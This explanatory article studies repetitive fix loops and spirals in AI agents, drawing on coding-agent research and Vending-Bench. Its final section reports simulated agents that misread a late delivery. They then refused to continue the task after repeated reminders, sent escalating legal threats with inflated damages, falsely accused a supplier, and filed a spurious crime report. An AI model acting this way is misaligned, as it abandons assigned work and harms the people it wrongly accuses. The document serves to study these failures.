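# Repetitive fix loops and behavioral spirals in long-running AI agents

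## What it means for an agent to be stuck

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until a task ends. People use agents to repair software, search the web, operate computers and run small businesses, and a single task can take hundreds of actions over hours or days. Errors are routine in runs that long. Usually the agent reads the error, changes something and continues, but sometimes it gets stuck. It applies the same failing repair again, alternates between two repairs, or misreads what happened and drifts into threats, despair or a refusal to continue. A stuck agent can be hard to recognize because a patient one may issue exactly the same command.

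### How an agent runs

The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, sends the model its input, carries out the actions the model requests and determines when to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action with its arguments, such as running a test or sending an email. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output, called the observation, to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle continues until the model produces a final message.

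A trajectory is the full record of a run. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) represents it as a list of triples, each containing a thought (the reasoning the model wrote), an action and a result.

Engineers call this cycle the "agent loop", which can be confusing because every healthy agent runs in one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) attributes the danger to the lack of an effective limit, without which the cycle can keep calling the model and its tools forever. A limit ends the run, but an agent limited to 100 steps can still spend 90 of them repeating itself. From here on, "loop" refers to that kind of repetition.

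The model chooses each action based on its context, which Anthropic defines as the set of tokens (words and fragments of words) that go into the model when it generates text. The model's only record of its earlier steps is that text and whatever the agent can look up with a tool.

### Where a failed attempt goes

A failed attempt becomes part of the context. In Codex, Bolin explains, each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, so the model sees the failure again at every later step. In *Handle tool calls*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the harness returns the error message as the tool's result and flags it as an error. The guide's examples include a weather service that is down and a call that lacks the required location. The call without a location will fail every time until the model supplies one, and Anthropic says Claude retries two or three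 times with corrections before it apologizes to the user. The weather service may recover by itself, and then the identical call would work.

A failing software test differs from both. The tool runs the test and correctly reports that it failed, but the model has to infer from that report whether the fault lies in the code, the test or the machine's setup.

An agent loses the record of its failures mainly through compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls will fill that space. The harness then replaces older history with a shorter summary. Codex does this automatically past a certain length, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes the same operation for Claude, with an option to keep the most recent turns word for word. A summary such as "Tried two changes to the parser, test still fails" is accurate but omits which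 changes the agent tried and whether the error message ever varied. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *DeLoop* that agents repeat themselves more often after a harness has compressed their history.

### A worked example

The following case is invented, but the fault is common. A user asks an agent to fix a function that reads dates in a Python package. A test gives the function 03/04/2026 and expects 3 April, but the function returns 4 March. The agent edits the package's source file. The test imports an installed copy of the package from a different folder, so editing the source file doesn't change the code being tested.

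1. The agent runs the test. It fails: expected 3 April, got 4 March.
2. The agent applies fix A, which changes the parser's format string so that the day comes first.
3. The agent runs the test. It fails with the same message.
4. The agent applies fix B, which restores the old format string and swaps day and month after parsing.
5. The agent runs the test. It fails with the same message.
6. The agent applies fix A again, in place of fix B.
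7. The agent runs the test. It fails with the same message.
8. The agent applies fix B again, in place of fix A.
9. The agent runs the test. It fails with the same message.

Either fix may be correct, but the agent can't tell because none of its test runs ran the edited code. One command would solve this by installing the package in "editable" mode, which lets developers change the source and rerun the tests at will. *Good Integration Practices*, part of the manual for the widely used Python testing tool pytest, recommends this setup.

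*SWE-Edit* (2026), a paper on how agents edit code, addresses this trap by including in its agent's instructions a line of Python that puts the repository first on the search path, so that the agent tests the local version and not an installed one. Some projects don't have this problem. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a paper on the running costs of coding agents, notes that the mathematics library sympy loads directly from its source folder, so edits take effect at once without a reinstall. An agent therefore has to check which copy of the code its test imports, for instance by printing the location of the imported file.

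The agent in the example has misread its environment and acts on the false belief that the test runs the file it has been editing. By step 5 it has good evidence against that belief, since two quite different edits to the date logic produced the same wrong date.

### Retry, loop, oscillation and spiral

A retry is a repeated attempt that has a real chance of producing a different result or new information, such as calling the weather service again after a server error. A loop is repeated action that produces no new information and no progress. A fix loop is a loop of attempts to repair the same fault, whether the repairs are identical or only superficially different. The date-parser run is a fix loop from step 6 onwards because the agent retests code when nothing has changed since the last test that could alter the outcome.

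The run is also an oscillation, or thrashing, meaning that the agent alternates between two or more states or fixes, each of which undoes the one before. Oscillation refers to the pattern of the repetition, so an agent that applied fix A four times in a row would be in a fix loop without oscillating.

An agent can also oscillate without trying to repair anything. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a run from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in which the agent had to put a cooled tomato in the microwave. The agent used Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then examined the microwave, opened it, saw the tomato, closed it and examined it again. Without intervention, it went on to the limit of 100 steps. Opening the microwave to look inside and closing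 it are each reasonable actions, but together they return the kitchen to its earlier state.

A spiral is a run in which each response to a perceived failure moves further from the task, in tone, stakes or subject. Suppose after step 9 the agent deletes the test, then reports that the repository is corrupt, then accuses a colleague of sabotage and declines to continue. None of these actions repeats an earlier one, so counting repetitions would not detect the spiral. Repeated failures in a loop can trigger a spiral, as can a single misread message.

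### The exact-repeat rule

For measurement, researchers need a rule that a computer can apply to a log. Chen and colleagues give a strict one. Let aₜ be the tool call at step t and oₜ the observation it returned. Let κ be a function that puts calls into a canonical form, so that differences in spacing or in the order of arguments do not matter. The signature of the step is the pair

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

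and step t is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. The observations must be identical to the byte. Chen and colleagues call such a step a looping action, and a run that contains at least one of them a looping run, even if the agent later recovers.

The paper's example comes from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server starting from row 3, column 0, and got back the cell "3,0". It ran the same search twice more and got the same cell, because it had never marked that server as visited. Both later searches are looping actions. Here the rule closely matches the ordinary meaning of being stuck, because the state could not change until the agent did something else, which it eventually did.

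The date parser is a harder case for the rule. At step 3 the agent makes the same call as at step 1 and gets the same failure, so the rule counts step 3 as a looping action. Yet any competent programmer would run the test after an edit, and the agent learned from the result that fix A had not helped. The rule treats an identical observation as worthless, but after a code change it can be the most useful clue available. The rule can also miss repeated tests. pytest normally prints how long a run took, and if that time changes by a hundredth of a second, the two outputs no longer match and the rule finds no repeat.

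Whether an agent counts as stuck therefore depends on what the rule compares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) checks only whether the same call recurs within a window of recent steps. Because it ignores the observation, it would flag a tenth step in which the test finally passed. Yu and colleagues compare both the call and the state in which the agent makes it, because a repeated action can be useful once the state has changed. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a study in which a language model tried to open a mechanical puzzle, counts any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents, compares only the states. It defines a cycle as a path that returns to an earlier state, and a loop as the same cycle twice in succession.

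The table applies each definition to the nine steps, assuming that the test output is identical every time and that the editing tool replaces one passage of text with another. Step 8 therefore repeats the call in step 4 exactly, but step 6 starts from different text than step 2 did. The table does not account for how many matches a working detector would require.

| Source | What has to match | Steps that match in the date-parser run |
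|---|---|---|
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | The call | 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, whatever the test returned |
| Chen and colleagues | The call and its observation | 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 |
| Yu and colleagues | The call and the state before it (here, the contents of the source file) | 7, 8 and 9 |
| *Probing an Embodied LLM* | Three or more actions in the same order | 3 to 5, which recur as 7 to 9 |
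| *TIDE* | A whole cycle of states, twice in succession | None yet; counting edits only, a third use of fix A at step 10 would complete one |

Comparing states comes closest to a programmer's judgement of this run, because it does not flag the sensible tests at steps 3 and 5. But someone has to decide which parts of the world make up the state. In a household simulation that is a short list of objects and places, but in a software project it could be every file, installed package and running process.

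Exact matching also handles polling badly. Suppose an agent starts a ten-minute build, checks every minute whether it has finished, and gets the reply "pending" nine times. The rule counts eight of those checks as looping actions, although the task requires waiting. If the replies also gave the percentage completed, the rule would find no loop. If the build had crashed without updating its status, the agent would be in a true loop, but its log would be identical to that of the healthy wait. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a desktop computer, treats repeated waiting as a possible loop, but uses a model to check that the next action would bring no progress before intervening.

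A flaky test, one that sometimes fails and sometimes passes on the same code, raises a similar problem. The standard way to identify one is to rerun it. The rerun counts as a looping action only if the test fails in the same way again, which the agent cannot know beforehand. Chen and colleagues chose as examples of reasonable retries moments when the same call had already returned different results earlier in the run. That is a sensible marker, but it does not help the first time something fails.

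### When another try is rational

How often should an agent retry before it concludes that the fault will not go away? A small calculation gives a feel for it. Suppose a call has just failed and the agent has no idea whether the fault is transient, such as a busy server, or permanent, such as a wrong address. It gives each a probability of 0.5. Suppose too that a retry succeeds half the time if the fault is transient and never if it is permanent. After k failed retries, Bayes' rule gives

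P(transient) = 0.5 × (1/2)ᵏ / [0.5 × (1/2)ᵏ + 0.5] = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ)

The chance that the fault is transient drops to 33% after one failed retry, 20% after two and 11% after three. The chance that the next retry works is half of that, so it falls from 25% before the first retry to about 6% after three failures.

A one-in-eighteen chance may justify rerunning a test that takes two seconds, but it probably doesn't justify retrying a payment, particularly as an earlier attempt may have gone through without a confirmation. The decision also depends on the alternatives. In the date-parser run, printing the location of the imported file would take about as much effort as one more test and would settle the question.

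The figures also depend on the assumptions. If a transient fault clears on only one retry in ten, three failures still leave a 42% chance that the fault is transient, but the next retry has only a 4% chance of working. So an agent can be right that a fault is temporary and still have little reason to retry immediately. The formula also treats retries as independent, but they often aren't. Ten calls within one second of a ten-minute outage provide about as much information as one call, so an agent learns more from each attempt if it waits between them.

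None of this helps at step 7 of the date-parser run. The test is deterministic and the installed copy has not changed, so fix A cannot work the second time.

### Persistence

A fix loop is harder to detect when it is superficially varied, meaning that the agent keeps trying different edits based on the same wrong hypothesis. Suppose that after step 5 the agent tries fixes C, D and E, each a new and plausible change to the parser. Comparing edits or file states finds no repetition, because every edit and every version of the file is new. But the agent is still assuming that the fault is in the file it is editing, and if the fault is elsewhere, none of these edits can succeed.

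The arithmetic for retries also applies to hypotheses. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the test runs the file it edited, and expects that, if so, a real change to the date logic has an 80% chance of altering the output. If two different edits leave the output unchanged, its confidence that the test runs that file should fall to about 26%. Trying a third way of swapping day and month would then be a poor use of the next step.

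*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how many steps agents waste in this pattern. It covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by agents built on seven models from 2025. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the point after which the agent never got back on course and labelled what it mostly did from there. In 24% of failed runs, the agent kept trying to fix a wrongly diagnosed cause, typically for another 21 steps, and these runs account for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. In 15% of failed runs, the agent stuck to essentially the same approach, and these runs account for 29% of the wasted steps.

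One of their cases resembles the date parser. An agent had to create a shared directory under /srv and began its command with sudo, a program that grants administrator rights. The command returned "sudo: not found", which means only that the program is missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and carefully configured a directory in the wrong place instead.

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so an agent that stopped at the first error would lose most of its successes. Successful and failed runs differed in how the agents responded to errors. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but 92% of successful runs contained a response to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

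Successful recoveries were also shorter than failed ones, with a median of 5 steps against 12, and Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the effort an agent spends on recovery. This advice calls for some caution because harder faults take longer to repair and are also less likely to be repaired, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than agents persisting too long. The annotators also knew how each run ended, which an agent can't know partway through.

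Repeating earlier work does not prove that an agent is stuck either. An agent often has to undo a bad edit before it can try a better one, so *TIDE* counts a return to an earlier state as a loop only if the agent then takes the same route again. Small variations on an earlier call can be a good sign. In the runs without compaction that Chen and colleagues examined, these variations were more common in tasks the agent solved than in tasks it failed. An agent might work on a difficult bug for fifty steps and fail its test twenty times without being stuck, as long as the failures keep narrowing down where the fault can be. In the date-parser run, the failures stopped narrowing it down at step 6. A persistent agent would have used that step to investigate why two different edits had produced the same wrong date.

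## Repeated failing fixes in coding agents

The date-parser run was invented, but researchers have studied thousands of logs from real coding agents and found similar behavior. Failed runs usually contain more repetition than successful ones. That doesn't show that repetition caused the failures, because failed runs come disproportionately from hard tasks, which can make even a good agent repeat itself.

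### Repetition in early repair agents

Bouzenia and Pradel labelled 120 runs by hand, 40 from each of three agents. RepairAgent worked on bugs in Java programs, while AutoCodeRover and OpenHands worked on issues reported in Python projects. About ten of each agent's runs had succeeded and thirty had failed. For every pair of consecutive actions, the annotators recorded how the second related to the first. They labelled a pair as a repetition if the agent repeated an action with the same parameters, for example by running a test twice without changing the code. The table shows the share of pairs that were repetitions.

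| Agent | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 7.3% |

All three agents repeated themselves more in failed runs, but the samples are small. AutoCodeRover's runs averaged six steps, so its ten successes contain only about fifty pairs of consecutive steps, and even the failed-run rate would predict just three or four repetitions. The measure also counts only immediate repeats, so it would be zero for the date-parser run, where edits and tests alternate.

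To find longer patterns, Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions into eight types and counted sequences of four. RepairAgent's failed runs often contained several fix attempts in a row, while its successful runs alternated fixes with reading code or explaining the bug. RepairAgent has to test each fix, but it seems to have made little use of the results. In failed runs, it often wrote that the previous fix had failed and that it needed a new one, but not why the fix had failed. The other two agents sometimes wrote several fixes in a row without running any tests.

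While working on a bug labelled Compress_13, RepairAgent lost a fix it had already found. At iteration 5 it wrote that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed. It then tried to refine the fix but submitted an empty one. At iteration 6 it wrote that the previous fixes had not worked and the bug was still there. The correct patch was available at that point, but the run continued to iteration 38, two short of the agent's limit.

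These agents are old. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, and the three agents together solved about 27% of their tasks. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025, since updated) reports that agents built on Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the issues in SWE-Bench Pro, a much harder set. The repetition rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent repeats itself.

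### Search loops, re-read churn and tool oscillation

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studied much newer agents. It tested five combinations of harness and model on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, for a total of 2,500 runs. The combinations were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode with each of those models and with GLM-5. A run counts as resolved if its final patch passes the task's tests.

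Their program, TraceProbe, converts each log into a standard list of actions and applies fixed rules to it. Three of the rules concern repetition:

- A search loop is at least 10 consecutive searches or file reads, with no file write and no validation command, such as a test run, between them.
- Re-read churn is at least 3 reads of the same file within 10 actions, with no write to that file in between.
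- Tool oscillation is at least 2 cycles of reading, writing and rereading one file in which the write failed or a later write replaced it.

The next table shows the share of runs that contained each pattern. The difficulty levels are based on human estimates of how long a fix would take. Easy means under 15 minutes, medium means up to an hour, and hard means more than an hour.

| Runs | Search loop | Re-read churn | Tool oscillation |
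|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 41.1% | 34.0% | 5.0% |
| Failed | 56.1% | 44.7% | 8.8% |
| On easy tasks | 34.2% | 25.5% | 3.4% |
| On medium tasks | 49.5% | 43.0% | 6.7% |
| On hard tasks | 67.6% | 51.6% | 13.8% |

Only tool oscillation resembles a fix loop, and it is rare even in failed runs. The rule for detecting it is also too narrow to catch the date-parser run, because that agent never rereads the file between edits.

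An agent that reads ten different files once each before its first edit would trigger the search-loop rule, but it isn't in a loop in the sense used here, because every read brings new information. Reading widely before editing may well be good practice. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks and found that those that made their first edit later tended to resolve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

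Repeated testing is just as ambiguous. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent working on the sympy library that ran one test eight times between steps 131 and 139. It filtered or searched the output differently each time to diagnose two exceptions, but never isolated the cause. In other runs, the agent repeated a test without changing its patch, even though the result was already clear. An exact-match rule would miss some of the eight sympy tests because the commands differed.

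Whether an agent edits more when it is failing seems to depend on the model. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a framework for tensor computation, Codex 5.3 made a median of 13 edits in failed runs and 5 in successful ones. The medians were 13 and 6 for Codex 5.4, and 10 and 11 for Claude 4.7. Failed runs may have involved larger tasks, so these counts are only a rough sign of repeated revision.

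### Do loops cause failure?

In the data of Shu and colleagues, 34% of the runs with a search loop failed, compared with 22% of the runs without one. It is tempting to conclude that loops cause failure and that an agent would solve more tasks if something stopped it from looping. That argument has four premises:

1. Runs with loops fail more often than runs without them.
2. This is not just because hard tasks produce both loops and failures.
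3. The loop begins while the run could still succeed.
4. More of these runs would succeed if the loop did not happen.

The association itself holds only in part. When Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, search loops were again more common in failed runs, but tool oscillation was now somewhat more common in resolved ones. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted how often agents returned to an earlier action in 4,000 runs with two harnesses and four models. Unresolved runs generally contained more returns, except with Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models, which routinely tested a patch several times before submitting it. Liu and colleagues also checked a sample of suspicious patterns by hand and judged none of those in the testing phase inefficient.

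Task difficulty explains a good part of the gap. Search loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% of runs on hard ones, while the failure rate rose from 15% to 60%. If the chance of a search loop depended only on difficulty, search loops would appear in 43.5% of resolved runs and 49.8% of failed ones, given the actual number of resolved and failed runs at each difficulty level. That gap is about 6 points, compared with the real gap of 15. Difficulty therefore explains about two-fifths of the association for search loops, and the same calculation gives about half for the other two patterns.

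The true share is probably larger, because three difficulty levels are a crude measure. More than half of the runs fall into the medium level, which must contain easier and harder tasks. Humans can also misjudge what is hard for an agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção identified 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each needed at most ten changed lines in a single file and human annotators had expected it to take less than an hour. In ten of the 12, the best agent made a mistake of architectural judgement, such as patching the code where the symptom appeared when the cause was elsewhere.

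A better way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare runs on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção did this for run length, since people often treat a long run as a sign that an agent is repeating itself. Each of their 19 agents took 14% to 112% more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful agents took more steps, averaging 44.0 compared with 39.6 for the failed ones. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

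This comparison has the opposite weakness, because it holds the task fixed but not the agent, and a better agent may both test more and solve more. Length is also only a loose proxy for looping. Two runs in the study each took 32 steps on the same bug in the astronomy library astropy. An agent using Kimi K2 read the code, produced a series of failing patches and eventually got a test to pass. An agent using GPT-4 made its first edit at step 1 and alternated between patches and runtime errors until the run ended.

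Shu and colleagues compared each failed run with a successful run on the same task. Depending on the pair of agents, the failed run differed clearly in its choice of files in 39% to 95% of comparisons, and in the stability of its edits, which covers unstable rewrites and repeated failed actions, in 15% to 44%. Failed runs therefore stood out more often for their choice of files than for thrashing. An agent may well start to loop because it is editing the wrong file.

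The timing of errors also supports this. Zhao and colleagues found that half of the failed runs their annotators examined had made their decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12. In half of the runs, no outward sign of the error appeared until about step 16. A loop that starts as a reaction to a visible error may therefore start too late to affect the outcome. However, "past recovery" here means only that the agent did not recover. If a loop prevented the recovery, the annotators would still have marked the run as lost from that point.

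To test what would happen without the loop, Liu and colleagues selected 86 cases in which an agent had repeatedly shown problems such as going round in cycles, and reran them with a monitor that interrupted the agent and told it what was wrong. Cycles had appeared in all the original cases, and the monitor removed them from more than 90%. The number of solved cases rose from 9 to 19.

That is evidence that loops do some harm, though the true effect may be smaller. The monitor also told agents to test their patches and to stop lingering in one phase, which could have helped without affecting loops. The scoring also favored the monitored runs, because an original case counted as solved only if every repeat of it succeeded. Perhaps more telling, the agents still failed on 67 of the 86 cases with nearly all of the cycles gone, so something other than the loop prevented success in most of these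 cases.

Loops probably cause a minority of failures and accompany many more. A loop is most convincing as the cause of a failure when it uses up a budget that the agent needed. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, an agent using the small model Devstral tried 183 times to replace text in one file, failed every time and hit its cost limit. Compress_13 is also a convincing case because the agent already had the correct patch, so task difficulty cannot explain the 32 iterations that followed.

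Some current agents rarely work long enough to start repeating failed fixes. *SWE-sweep* (2026) asked agents to find and fix as many bugs as they could in each of 100 repositories. The agents stopped well within their budgets because they judged the work done. Agents that stop too early need a reason to continue, which a rule against repetition would not provide.

### What another repair attempt is worth

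A loop wastes effort even if it does not cause the failure, so it matters how quickly the value of another attempt falls. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the harness of that name, reported an early measurement using GPT-4 Turbo. An agent attempting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. Success meant only that the edit was well formed, so the figures measure the agent's use of its editing tool, not its ability to fix bugs.

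Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured repair itself. They gave 18 models short Python problems from a benchmark called HumanEval, let each model revise its failed solutions several times, and fitted the results to an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems solved on the first try, E(t) is the effectiveness of debugging attempt t, and λ is the rate of decay. For the 24-billion-parameter version of Devstral, λ was 0.64, so each attempt was about half as effective as the one before. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, λ was 1.33, so each attempt was only about a quarter as effective as the one before. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved essentially all the problems within two attempts, which left too few data points to fit a curve.

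A model's success rate can fall with each attempt even if its ability stays the same, because later attempts include only the bugs that earlier ones failed to fix. Suppose that a model can fix half of all bugs, with a 60% chance on each attempt, and can never fix the other half. It fixes 30% of the bugs on the first attempt. Of the bugs still unfixed before each later attempt, it fixes 17% on the second, 8% on the third and 4% on the fourth.

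Adnan and Kuhn's other experiment helps separate the two explanations. They again gave each model six attempts in total, but at a point chosen from its decay curve, they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. They tried two restart points on nine models, and accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6% to 82.3%. Because the problems and the number of attempts were unchanged, a selection of hard problems cannot explain the gain, and something about continuing from the failed attempts must have held the models back.

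The result has limits. Adnan and Kuhn chose the restart points using the same benchmark they tested them on. The four models that already solved about 90% or more of the problems gained at most about three points. Each HumanEval problem requires only a single short function, so discarding a failed attempt loses almost no work. An agent that has spent two hours exploring a large codebase would lose more in a restart.

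*Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) found an even steeper drop when a model repaired rejected steps in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. With one typical setting, the first repair gained about 0.46 solved theorems for each extra second of average running time, while the second and third gained only 0.02 to 0.03. The paper attributes this to the fact that only a small fraction of failures, mostly shallow ones, can be repaired. It recommends one or two repairs at most.

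The most recent figures on coding agents come from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), in which agents worked through chains of 20 requests on one codebase and hidden tests checked each submission. When a submission failed, the experimenters told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try again. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failures in the first round and 54% to 59% after eight. No round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. If each failure had an independent 30% chance of repair in every round, eight rounds would have fixed 94% of them. So some failures must have been much harder to repair than others, or later attempts must have been worse than the first, or both.

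Cuadron and Gupta also tried a fresh start, and it did not help, but their restart was different from Adnan and Kuhn's. Adnan and Kuhn discarded the failed code and had the model write a new solution. Cuadron and Gupta started a new conversation but kept the faulty code, and they did not tell the agent that anything was wrong with it, so it had no reason to look for the mistake.

Telling agents which tests failed helped more than giving them further attempts. When Cuadron and Gupta named the failing tests once, the agents repaired about as many failures as they did after three rounds of being told only that their fix was rejected. The name of a failing test gives the agent a specific behavior to investigate. Without it, the agent has to guess which of its assumptions about the code is wrong, and it may keep that assumption and change something else.

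## How a misread delivery derailed agents in a simulated vending business

An agent can hold on to a wrong assumption even when no code is involved. Some well-documented cases come from a simulated vending-machine business, where agents believed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't and responded to the resulting error with legal threats, despair or silence. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation and reproduces parts of the runs. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when running businesses.

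### The simulation

The agent starts with $500 and has to make money from one vending machine, which costs it $2 a day. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email, and decides what to sell and at what price. A second agent, the sub-agent, does the physical work. It can stock the machine, collect the cash, set prices and count what the machine holds. The main agent gives it instructions in plain language.

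Software simulates the rest of the world. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply using web information about that company. A formula simulates customers' purchases based on price, variety, weekday, season and weather. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A separate tool skips to the next morning, when the agent learns what it sold and whether it has new email.

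The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, a little over 20,000 words, though the agent can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times, and one person who did not know the task played it once, for five hours. The score is net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

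| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 13% |
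| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 16% |

These models are long out of date, but the gap between their average and worst runs is still instructive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made over two and a half times as much as the human on average, yet it sold nothing in its worst run. Six of the nine models had at least one run without a sale. There was only one human run, so it is unclear how much human results would vary, although the player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried.

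### The morning of a delivery

Backlund and Petersson found that the models reacted to trouble in different ways but usually got into it in the same way:

1. The agent orders stock, and a confirmation email gives an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes that the goods are in storage. They may in fact arrive later in the day, and a separate email announces them when they do.
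3. The agent tells the sub-agent to stock the machine.
4. The sub-agent reports an error because the goods are not there.
5. The agent settles on some other explanation, such as a broken system, a dishonest supplier or a failing business.
6. The agent acts on that explanation, and the goods that arrive a few hours later sit unused.

Everything is working at step 4. The error message is accurate, and the agent could recover by waiting for the email or checking storage again later. Even skipping to the next morning would cost only the $2 fee.

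The error is also strong evidence that the goods have not arrived, just as the unchanged test output in the date-parser run was evidence that the test did not use the edited file. The agents in these runs kept their false beliefs and treated the evidence against them as a new problem to explain.

### Four runs

The most famous of these runs is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest, which lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent could not stock the machine because its orders had not arrived, though it believed they had. It also misunderstood the bankruptcy rule, thinking the business would end after ten days without sales rather than ten unpaid fees. It searched the web for a way to reach the company's top executives, then emailed an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. About fifty messages later, it announced that it was closing the business.

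The next $2 fee left the account as usual. Sonnet took this for an unauthorized charge on a business that no longer existed, and it wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report a cyber financial crime. When an agent produces text without a tool call, the harness sends an automatic reminder: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." Sonnet replied that it could not and would not continue, because the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. After further reminders, it produced an imitation of a federal crime database, then declared that the laws of physics made the business impossible, and finally sent an empty message.

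Claude 3.5 Haiku ordered $272.50 of goods from a supplier, Adrian Everett. It checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that Everett had taken the money and sent nothing. It then emailed him every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually shortening the deadline to one second. The email with the one-second deadline demanded $30,926.50, including $30,500 for the destruction of the business. Later the agent told its sub-agent, which could only look after the vending machine, to prepare a small-claims filing and a press campaign. The claim eventually reached $54,520.50, while the daily fee used up the agent's remaining money and the goods sat in storage.

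In o3-mini's worst run, the agent also mistook goods in transit for delivered goods and looked for someone to resolve the problem. Then it stopped making tool calls and instead wrote in ordinary text that it was advancing to the next day with the wait_for_next_day tool. The harness runs only correctly formatted calls, so the agent just got the reminder again. It wrote almost the same sentence again, and it failed to make a working call for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. A detector that compares tool calls and their observations would miss this repetition because the agent was making no tool calls.

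At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and that it could not continue. More than 700 messages later, it was writing messages that begged for something to do, offered to search for cat videos, and asked whether it was just a collection of algorithms. It then began to write about itself in the third person, as a listless agent reluctantly checking its inbox. At message 1,081, still in this narration, it reread an email and noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods must have arrived since. The agent asked the sub-agent to restock, which worked, and it went on to make some sales.

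Some derailed runs were undramatic. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location, when it had actually failed to work out how to stock the machine. It set about getting permits and meeting vendors to find a better spot. This was also a spiral, because each step took the agent further from the machine it already had, even though each message would look businesslike on its own.

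### What the false belief cannot excuse

Much of this behavior looks reasonable given what the agent believed. A shopkeeper who paid for goods that never arrived would write to the supplier, and someone who had closed a business and still saw money leaving the account would complain. So it makes sense to separate the mistaken belief, and the check that would have corrected it, from the actions that would have been wrong even if the belief had been true.

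Haiku could easily have found the goods by using the main agent's tool to list what was in storage again on any later day. The supplier's denial of the accusation was a good reason to check, because the supplier might have been right.

Sonnet could have checked its bank balance. Its imitation crime report listed $24 stolen and $476 remaining, which add up to the $500 it started with. $476 is also the lowest final net worth in Sonnet's five runs. If the report was accurate, no supplier had charged the agent for anything, and perhaps no order had gone through. That doesn't fit easily with Backlund and Petersson's account, in which the orders were still on their way, and a tally from the middle of a breakdown is weak evidence. Still, an agent whose balance had fallen only because of fees should have asked its supplier whether the order existed before writing to any executives.

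Haiku took other steps that would have been wrong even if Everett really had kept its money. Suppliers' replies reach the agent only when a new day begins, so no supplier could have met a one-second deadline, and a claim for $30,500 had no basis in a business that started with $500. More importantly, Haiku still had most of its other $227.50 when the trouble began. An agent that thinks a supplier has cheated it should buy from a different one, but Haiku spent more than a hundred simulated days pursuing Everett.

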